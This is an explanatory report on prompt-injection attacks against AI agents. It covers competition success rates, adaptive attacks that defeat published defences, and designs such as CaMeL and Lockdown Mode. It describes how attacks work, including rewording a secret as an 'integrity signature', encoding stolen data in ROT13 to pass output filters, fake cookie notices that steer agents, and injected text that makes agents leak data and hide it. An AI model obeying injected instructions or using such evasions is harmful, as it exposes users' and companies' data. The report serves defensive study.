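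Some of the later traffic would be even harder to recognise. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi model. Because these questions came from real people, they lacked the repetitive wording that gave the earlier campaigns away. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that some of the rerouted exchanges contained sensitive information about individuals and large companies, and that Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers where their questions went.

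### What the countermeasures cost honest users

A developer can stop the attack on the last layer by removing the logit bias setting. But customers use it to keep a model's output within a fixed set of words, and researchers use it to imitate further training. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would preserve some of these uses. A developer could also let customers use either logit bias or log probabilities, but not both in one query. That makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The cost of extracting ada's last layer would rise from $4 to $40, and the estimate for the newer GPT-3.5 model from $8,000 to $80,000, but neither sum would deter a serious rival. Adding random noise to the scores can also stop the attack, but it makes them less accurate for honest customers.

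The developer could also limit how many biased queries anyone may send for the same prompt, since the attacker needs at least *h* scores for each prompt. To enforce the limit, the developer would have to compare prompts across all its customers, because an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts. Carlini and colleagues consider such comparisons a significant privacy risk.

Removing repeated text from the training data may not make memorised text harder to extract. Nasr and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open models, and found that versions trained on data without duplicates produced memorised text slightly more often than the ordinary versions. For the smaller model, the rates were 0.58% of tokens without duplicates and 0.45% with them. A filter on the output can block long exact quotations, but Ahmed and colleagues got around Gemini's filter by changing the settings and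 rewording the request. A stricter filter would also block books that are out of copyright, such as *Frankenstein*, unless the developer kept a list of permitted books.

Query limits affect the alleged distillation campaigns very unevenly. Dividing Anthropic's figures by the number of accounts gives the average load per account.

| Campaign | Accounts | Queries per account per day |
|---|---|---|
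| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | About 280 |
| Moonshot's rerouted questions, over ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit of 100 queries a day per account would have forced Alibaba to find about 30,000 accounts, but it wouldn't have affected Moonshot's rerouting. It would also stop many programmers partway through the morning, because a coding agent sends a new query after every step.

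Anthropic relies more on detection. It has built classifiers to detect attempts to draw out the model's reasoning and coordinated activity across accounts, and it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Detection is difficult because distillers are rare among customers. Suppose a service has ten million honest accounts and 3,500 fraudulent ones, and its detector wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand. It would flag 10,000 honest accounts, nearly three times the total number of fraudulent ones. The developer can reduce these errors by waiting for more evidence, but the distiller keeps collecting answers in the meantime.

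Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Genuine students, researchers and founders must now pass the same checks. The company is also working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This will be difficult where customers and distillers want the same thing, such as a clear explanation of each step, which helps customers check an answer and is what distillers most want to collect.

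## How often attacks succeed in tests on current models

EchoLeak and CamoLeak had to work only once to prove that a leak was possible. To judge how likely such an attack is to succeed, researchers attack a system many times and report the attack success rate,

ASR = successful attacks / attempts.

Studies count successes and attempts differently. Some count a success when the agent takes a harmful action, while others also require the agent to hide it from the user. An attempt may be one message, a session of many messages, or a scenario that the attacker can try 100 times. In Anthropic's testing, attacks on the same model had a success rate of 0.5% on one test and 7% on another.

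### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, runs public competitions with prizes for attacking AI agents that use simulated tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition that Gray Swan ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up that covered only indirect injection.

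| | First competition | Indirect injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Date | March and April 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| What counts as success | The agent breaks a stated policy | The agent does the harm and, in most scenarios, hides it from the user |

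About 3.4% of attempts succeeded in the first competition and 3.2% in the second. The published average for the first competition is higher, at 12.7%, because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. By that measure, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. The 27.1% and the second competition's 3.2% have different denominators, scenarios and definitions of success, so the gap between them does not show that models became eight times safer within a year.

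Replaying the same attacks on an older and a newer model gives better evidence of progress. Dziemian's team reran 2,679 successful attacks from the second competition. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

Attack success rates in the second competition ranged from 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% of 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Capability explained little of the difference between models, since scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success rates, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.31, p = 0.3). The developer mattered more, and attacks succeeded least often against the Claude and GPT families.

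Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while real attackers usually have to guess both. But the rates include beginners' failed attempts, and a few skilled participants found a large share of the successful attacks, so a skilled attacker could do better than the average even with less information. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning turned off, so the rates may be different in ordinary use.

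### How well attacks transfer between models

An attacker can save effort by developing an attack on one model and reusing it on another. In the second competition, the 44 selected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. Practising on a weak open model is therefore poor preparation for attacking the strongest closed ones, but an attacker can usually buy access to the closed model and practise on that.

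Some attacks needed hardly any changes between tasks. One participant submitted 63 near-identical texts that presented the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A similar template from the first competition succeeded in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash with only the harmful task swapped. The most successful general strategy in the second competition was fake reasoning, which Ye and colleagues studied, but it worked only 4.3% of the time.

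Gray Swan has repeated the indirect injection competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection. Participating developers receive the attacks made on their own models and can use those attacks in training. A model's good result on attacks from the previous round may therefore partly reflect training on them.

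### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from the card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The results give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
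|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

According to TechFeed, a Japanese news site, the test consists of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes to replace an older test on which Claude models had nearly reached the limit. All the models in the table faced the same test, so the comparison is more useful than most. But Anthropic published the comparison and helped design the test, and a fixed set of attacks can't include those invented later for Opus 5.

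Results for a single model also depend heavily on its task. On the test above, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. When Anthropic tested it in a coding environment with Shade, a Gray Swan program that adapts its attacks to the model's responses, 7.03% of single attempts succeeded. Additional safeguards cut that to 2.09%, according to VentureBeat, which also reports that attackers did much better against the unprotected browser agent.

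Opus 5 did far better in the browser. Anthropic reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios, as described in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with that result, because

(1 − 0.023)¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) says OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 had few failures on direct injections but more when attacks came through tools and outside content. These results can't be ranked against Anthropic's browser result, because each company chose its own tasks, attacks and safeguards.

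Tests by outside researchers also have problems. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of 40 agent tasks, reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judges the outcomes and 15.4% when fixed rules do. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 3.2%, but its runs had hit a spending limit and stopped early, so *INFUSE* warns against treating the low rate as evidence of security. Newer or larger models weren't consistently safer. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, compared with 12.6% for GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

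Attackers can also use better models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) describes groups of AI agents that work together to write prompt injections. The strongest configurations succeeded even against the most robust models tested, and the method worked much better when the attacking agents were highly capable.

### One attempt or a hundred

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high risk if the attacker keeps trying. By the same calculation as for RAND's scores, 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each succeed at least once with probability

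1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Anthropic has reported a 1% attack success rate against an attacker who adapts and combines known techniques, and considers that rate a meaningful risk, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. If each attempt independently succeeded at that rate, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one success by the 69th attempt.

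But real attempts are rarely independent, so this calculation can be far off, as Anthropic's results over repeated attempts show. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from SuperAlign, a security vendor's blog.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
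|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a desktop | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, newer injection test | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer injection test | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The measured rates are all below the prediction, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never works in the other nine. The average is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak scenario but none of the others, so the success rate is 10% and not 63%. In general, if the attacker makes *n* attempts on each scenario, scenario *i* has success probability *pᵢ* and the average is *p̄*, then

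average of [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − *p̄*)ⁿ,

with equality for more than one attempt only if all the scenarios are equally vulnerable. This is little comfort to a company whose assistant happens to be the weak scenario.

Sending one crafted email to 100 companies is different from making 100 attempts on one company. If all the companies use the same assistant, the email may work on many of them or on none. With a 1% chance of success at each company, the average number of victims is still one, but the chance of at least one victim is lower than the 63% expected from 100 independent attempts.

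Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure. For *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) built a program that typed attacks into a chatbot to extract three secrets from its instructions. It made ten attacks per round and used the best of them to write the next ten. None of the defences that relied on a model had failed completely after 25 rounds, but all of those that the team tested for longer failed completely between rounds 39 and 277. The breakthroughs came suddenly after a long period in which almost nothing leaked, so a test that stopped after 25 rounds, or 250 attacks, would have underestimated the attacker's chance of success.

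Such a program needs access to the chatbot's responses. An attacker who opens issues on a public GitHub project may get them, since the agent often replies publicly. Emailing an office assistant usually reveals nothing to the attacker unless stolen data arrives, and repeated emails may alert the company. The success rates measured over many attempts therefore apply better to systems that answer strangers than to an assistant that reads a private mailbox.

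### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Developers often use adversarial training, detectors that screen incoming text, and warning prompts that tell the model to distrust outside text or remind it of the user's request. The first two are on RAND's list. Researchers often test a new defence against a fixed list of old attacks, and the defence may do well because its designers had those attacks in mind.

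In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker tunes to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their automated attacks repeatedly generate candidate texts, run them against the defended system, score the results, and use the best to produce the next candidates.

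The researchers used three kinds of automated search. One uses the model's internal mathematics to calculate which changes to the text should help the attack. Another trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding it for successes. The third repeatedly picks the most promising attacks and has a language model rewrite them. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

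| Kind of defence | Name | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Warning prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% each |
| Warning prompt | RPO, against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Adversarial training | StruQ | 100% |
| Adversarial training | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Adversarial training | Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% each |
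| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

The original papers on most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. With fixed attacks, Nasr's team also measured rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and Meta SecAlign's published rate was 2%. The defences were tested on different tasks against different attackers, so the table doesn't show which is best.

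Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still acts on it. Attackers got around this by presenting their own task as a step that the model had to complete first. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise the outside text. If the model takes the same action again, the text must have prompted it. The attackers defeated this check by telling the model to ignore their instructions if it was only summarising the text.

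Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker generous resources. Against the detectors, for instance, the search program received the detector's confidence score after each try, which an outsider attacking Microsoft's email filter couldn't see. They follow the usual security practice of assuming that the attacker knows the design and can run a large search. The results are strong evidence that these defences can fail, but they don't show what resources a real attacker would need. The human participants needed less help, and collectively they broke every scenario in a subset where the automated search broke 69%.

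### The same theft in different words

A defence may detect a theft only when the attacker describes it plainly. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave an agent a made-up secret token and asked it to summarise a web page containing an injection. They told the agent not to send the token anywhere except to one trusted server. Its tools recorded what it tried to do without carrying it out, so the token could not leak. An attack counted as successful if the agent tried to send the token to another server after reading the injected page, but not after reading a clean version.

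OpenAI's GPT-4o resisted all 200 attempts to make it leak a token in ten classes of plainly worded attack. Rahman and Kim then reworded the request in eight ways, for example by calling the token an integrity signature that every message needed. GPT-4o leaked the token every time in two of the new versions and 40% of the time across all eight. Leak rates were higher with the reworded requests on five of the six models tested.

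Small changes in wording had a large effect on success rates. Five paraphrases of the signature attack succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, averaging 52%, and an attacker who tried three at random would succeed about 96% of the time. This estimate is fragile because it comes from only five wordings, all based on a page that already worked. Paraphrases of another successful attack averaged 14%, and 13 pages written from scratch around new excuses failed in all 130 trials. Finding a working template seems to be the hard part, since rewording one takes little effort.

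GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates don't apply to the newest models. The same attacks failed in all 48 trials on the ChatGPT product, though Rahman and Kim couldn't tell which part of the product stopped them. But results were similarly uneven for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of attacks on automatically written compliance documents, plain attempts to override the model's instructions never worked, and attempts to make it leak data worked only 2% of the time. The average across all attack types was 10.7%, so other types must have worked far more often.

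The framing study also tested warning prompts. GPT-4o leaked the token in 31.9% of the reworded attacks when told to keep it confidential, and in 38.1% without that instruction. This difference is too small to distinguish from normal variation between runs. A longer warning, which listed ways of sending the token and prohibited sending it in any form, stopped all 120 attempts. Without the words "in any form", 39 of 80 attacks succeeded. A developer would have to predict which phrase will matter, and an attacker could keep searching for wording that the warning doesn't cover.

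### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Adding more attacks should improve adversarial training, but only if the model learns something new from them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that generate attacks for this training, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

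They then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both against three attack methods that neither had seen. The most successful of the three hijacked the PISmith-trained copy in 47.5% of test tasks and the RL-Hammer-trained copy in 27.5%. PISmith's collection was bigger but gave the weaker defence. The comparison covers only the two trained copies, so it doesn't show that training made either worse than the original model.

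The evidence for a general pattern is thin. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that the percentages represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and that the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The standard error of the difference is roughly

√(0.475 × 0.525 / 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 / 40) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points could still be chance. PISmith's attacks also gave a weaker defence in two of three other comparisons, but the gaps there were only one or two tasks.

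The proposed explanation is still plausible. Once an attack generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn rewards indefinitely by rewording the trick. Both programs reward variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that the program could score as varied by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To reward new tricks instead, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of basic strategies. Another model scores how well this list explains a new attack, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The extra reward for the attack generator is

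*r* = *success* × (1 − *score*),

where *success* is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. Rewording a known trick earns almost nothing.

The resulting collection was the largest of the three, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and gave the best defence in all four comparisons. So a large collection isn't harmful as long as the attacks differ in substance.

PIPETTE also changes how the model learns from the attacks. Ordinary training often gives one score for the whole task, so a model that ignores an injection but abandons the user's request gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE adds a score for each token *y*,

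*r*(*y*) = log [*P*(*y* | told to ignore the injection) / *P*(*y* | told to obey it)],

and, after adjusting for the average score, rewards tokens that are more likely under the first instruction. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks with no attack, slightly more than the untrained model's 61.9%.

Against attackers that rewrote their text up to about 250 times, the full PIPETTE method cut the success rate in the stronger of two searches from 92.5% to 10% on GPT-OSS-20B and from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B. These are large improvements, but the attackers used a small language model and had no instructions designed to defeat PIPETTE. The same search succeeded against a version of Meta SecAlign only 12.5% of the time, whereas Nasr's team reached 96%. The two tests used different tasks and perhaps different versions of the model, but the gap is a good reason to wait for tests with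 a stronger attack before relying on PIPETTE's figures.

### What detectors catch and what they cost

A detector can stop an attack that would have fooled the agent, because it only looks for attacks. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether a page contained instructions to disclose, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 of the reworded attacks and no clean pages, even though GPT-4o-mini often leaked the secret token when it was the agent. The detector's prompt described this kind of attack, so a general-purpose detector would probably do worse, especially against agent data injection.

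Detectors can also stop the user's work, because some discard an entire email or web page, including the information the user asked for, if they find an injection. He et al. measured this effect for Qwen3-4B, using five kinds of fixed attack on 420 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks finished under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% |
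| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 25.5% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| PIPETTE | 0.5% | 57.9% |

PromptGuard prevented most of the attacks, but the agent finished far fewer tasks than it did with no defence. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a company's work could exploit this by putting an obvious injection in every document. With no attack, the agent finished slightly more tasks with either detector than without one, so testing only on clean documents would not have revealed the problem.

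A filter on the output avoids some of these difficulties because it looks for the stolen data rather than the attack. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work at a company that sells AI security tools, tested a filter that blocked any reply containing text from the chatbot's instructions, and recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. However, they counted a secret as leaked only if it appeared word for word, which is also what the filter blocked, so a reply with the secret spelled backwards would have counted as safe.

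Rahman and Kim tried that trick against a similar filter of their own, and the reversed token got past it every time. They changed the filter to undo reversal and several other encodings, but an attack using ROT13, a simple letter-substitution code, succeeded in all 20 trials. When they instead blocked every message to an unapproved server, the encoding no longer mattered. That rule fails if an approved server passes the data on, as Teams did in EchoLeak.

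## CaMeL and Lockdown Mode: limiting what a hijacked system can do

Developers use detectors and adversarial training to keep a model from obeying an attacker. CaMeL and Lockdown Mode are built on the assumption that it sometimes will, and they use ordinary software to limit the damage. CaMeL checks where an agent's data came from before each action. Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, closes routes by which data could leave.

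### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") in 2025. It builds on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern of April 2023, which divides an assistant's work between two large language models. The privileged model can use tools but receives only the user's request. The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and files but has no tools. Its output goes into named slots, and the privileged model can refer to a slot without receiving its contents.

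Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that Debenedetti and colleagues found in his design. An attacker can't give the privileged model new instructions, but he can mislead the quarantined model about a fact that a later step will use, such as an email address. CaMeL adds a way to track such facts:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It writes the whole program before anything opens an outside email or file.
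2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that executes a program step by step, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and asks for an answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. These tags are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name.
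5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

A value computed from other values inherits their sources:

sources(*f*(*a*, *b*)) = sources(*a*) ∪ sources(*b*).

An attacker therefore can't make an address look trustworthy by having the quarantined model extract or reword it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, states the guarantee that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted.

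### Sending Bob a file

In the CaMeL paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model writes a plan to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it to him.

Suppose an attacker can edit the notes. The table compares the dual LLM pattern with two policies that a company might write for CaMeL. One requires that the user already trusts the recipient. The other also requires that the recipient has permission to read the file. "Stopped" means that the software refuses or asks the user.

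| What the attacker puts in the notes | Dual LLM pattern | CaMeL, trusted recipient | CaMeL, trusted recipient with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command to forward the user's mailbox | Mailbox stays private | Mailbox stays private | Mailbox stays private |
| His own address in place of Bob's | Attacker gets the file | Stopped | Stopped |
| The name of a file that Bob may not read | Bob gets it | Bob gets it | Stopped |
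| The name of another file that Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong file | Bob gets the wrong file | Bob gets the wrong file |

The command fails under all three designs because the plan has no step that forwards a mailbox, and the quarantined model can't add one. The false address exploits the flaw in the dual LLM pattern, but CaMeL stops it because the address came from the notes and isn't one the user trusts. The false file names matter most if the attacker is Bob or somebody who can read Bob's email. No policy on recipients and permissions can catch the last file name, since the user is allowed to send Bob that file.

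CaMeL also stops some legitimate requests. If Bob has a new address, it comes from the same notes and carries the same tags as the attacker's address, so the software has to ask the user. The user then has to know Bob's address or check it with Bob, which is part of the work the user wanted to avoid.

The same approach would protect the furniture maker's supplier records. If the assistant took a bank account number from a price list, the system would record the price list as the number's source, and a policy could stop the assistant from writing the number into the purchasing system.

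### How many tasks CaMeL still finishes

Most of the published results for CaMeL come from AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks that Choi and colleagues used to test agent data injection. *SecOPD* (2026) describes a version with 949 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's task. Testers report how many of the user's tasks the agent finishes, with and without an attack, and how many of the attacker's tasks it carries out. A hijacked agent may still do what the user asked, so one run can count as both a finished task and a successful attack.

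Debenedetti and colleagues, quoted by Willison, write that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all of the benchmark's attacks with comparable task performance. "Comparable" is a generous description of that performance. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67%, and in tests by Choi and colleagues, the strict setting more than halved the rate, to 36.5%. The strict setting may not explain the whole gap between 67% and 36.5%, because the tests may have used different models and versions of CaMeL.

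*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) also compares defences. On a selection of existing test cases, no attack succeeded against the recent model it tested, with or without a defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL finished only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean incoming text, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent finished 90% of its tasks.

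All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, one attack got past CaMeL and three got past PromptArmor, too small a difference to show which is more secure. The system finished 11 tasks with CaMeL and 36 with PromptArmor, a difference too large to be chance. PromptArmor looks like the better choice on these figures, but it depends on a model's judgement, and an attacker who adapts to it may succeed much more often.

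*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against such an attacker, using a program that rewrote injections after learning only whether each one had worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, one of the detectors Nasr's team had tested, blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. Of the five defences that kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, only Progent, which restricts tool calls by written rules, did the same against rewritten ones. The comparison favours controls on actions over filters on text, although Ma and colleagues also found that most of the ten defences either failed against attacks or made the agent much less useful.

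### What CaMeL asks of its users

Somebody has to write a policy for every tool and keep it up to date. Tallam and Miller expect that in companies with hundreds of tools, different teams will write inconsistent or duplicate rules. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, doubts that end users can manage such policies, because he finds Amazon's access rules hard to follow himself.

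Debenedetti and colleagues also warn of "user fatigue". If the software asks for approval too often, people start saying yes to everything. Willison's example is Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher who fell for a phishing email in March 2025 while jet-lagged. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions into three groups so that the software asks less often. An assistant could list calendar events freely, ask for a quick confirmation before moving a file, and require stronger approval to send an email or transfer money. They don't report testing this scheme with CaMeL.

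Running two models also takes time. Tallam and Miller estimate that reading ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds, based on GPT-4's response times of one to two seconds. To reduce the delay, a system can use ordinary software to extract data from structured files, or put several documents into one request. The quarantined model can also be much smaller than the privileged one. If it runs on the user's own computer, the company that provides the privileged model sees the request but none of the private emails or files.

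### Attacks and tasks outside CaMeL's protection

CaMeL controls an agent's actions, but users also act on what the agent tells them. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. The agent may repeat the instruction in its summary, and the user may follow it. Similarly, the furniture maker's assistant could still report that a supplier's prices hadn't changed.

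CaMeL also treats everything the user types as trusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's email into a request, any instructions in it reach the privileged model directly. A company could require users to attach outside text as a file, so that only the quarantined model reads it.

A third gap is the side channel, where the attacker learns a secret from what a program does instead of from the data it sends. If a plan contacts a website once for each item in a private list, the website's owner can count the requests. An error that occurs only under some private condition reveals one bit. A four-digit code contains

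log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits,

so 14 well-chosen yes-or-no signals would reveal it. But the attacker can't write the plan, and has to hope that the user's own request leads to one with a suitable loop or error. The strict setting reduces this risk by treating an action inside such a loop as influenced by the data, which may also explain part of its cost in finished tasks.

For an everyday assistant, CaMeL's most serious limit is that it can't handle requests that leave the actions to outside text, such as "do what the project manager's email asks". The planner can't read the email, so it doesn't know which steps to write. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that CaMeL lets no context return from the quarantined model to the privileged one. Ma and colleagues found that these open requests are also the easiest to attack under existing defences,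 much easier than requests that name the action and leave only a detail to look up. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes a later paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and other organisations. Its designs also trade capability for security, deliberately preventing an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Screens, teams of agents and advance checks

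An agent that operates a computer through the screen normally looks at the screen after every click, which exposes the planner to whatever a web page displays. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) instead have the privileged model write a plan with branches for every outcome it predicted. A quarantined vision model looks at the screen and answers questions, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter picks the matching branch.

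These plans average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks. That is a large loss, but Foerster and colleagues had to show that planning without seeing the screen was possible at all.

An attacker can't add a step to such a plan but can influence which branch the agent follows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement contained a fake cookie notice. The plan already included a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies are hard to apply here because the action is only a click at a position on the screen. A policy can block an email to a stranger, but it can't be used to tell whether a click is safe from the coordinates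 alone, without information about what is there.

Foerster and colleagues examined two checks against branch steering. One compares the picture with the page's underlying code, and the other asks a second vision model. The fake notice defeated the first because the attacker controls the code of his own advertisement. They attacked the second with the older kind of adversarial example, making small calculated changes to an image so that the vision model's answer looked plausible to the checker.

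Dividing work among several agents creates another gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) tested a system in which each agent had its own copy of CaMeL. A coordinating agent included text from a website in its instructions to an agent that used Slack. The Slack agent treated the text as part of a trusted request and planned the attacker's action. The few successful attacks all worked this way. No attacks succeeded when the researchers sent outside data between agents on a separate channel, still marked as untrusted.

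Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, address a different limitation. CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so an agent may do an hour of work before a policy refuses its last step. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a diagram of all the paths it could take and checks them before any tool runs. For a security team, the rule might be

Always(isolated(*computer*) ⇒ approved(*computer*)),

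meaning that no path may disconnect a computer from the network without approval. If a path breaks the rule, the software describes it to the privileged model, which can add the missing approval. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the diagram finite, so it will sometimes reject a safe plan.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

Lockdown Mode removes the third condition of a leak, a channel for sending data out. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for business, education and healthcare customers and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says it is meant for a small group of users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the restrictions.

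| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | A live request with stolen text in its address |
| Images in answers | No images from the web | The image trick in EchoLeak and CamoLeak |
| Deep Research, which investigates a question on the web | Off | Many live requests during one task |
| Agent Mode, which operates a browser | Off | Forms, messages and purchases |
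| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | No network access | Requests by code that ChatGPT has written |
| File downloads | Off | Requests for a file at the attacker's address |

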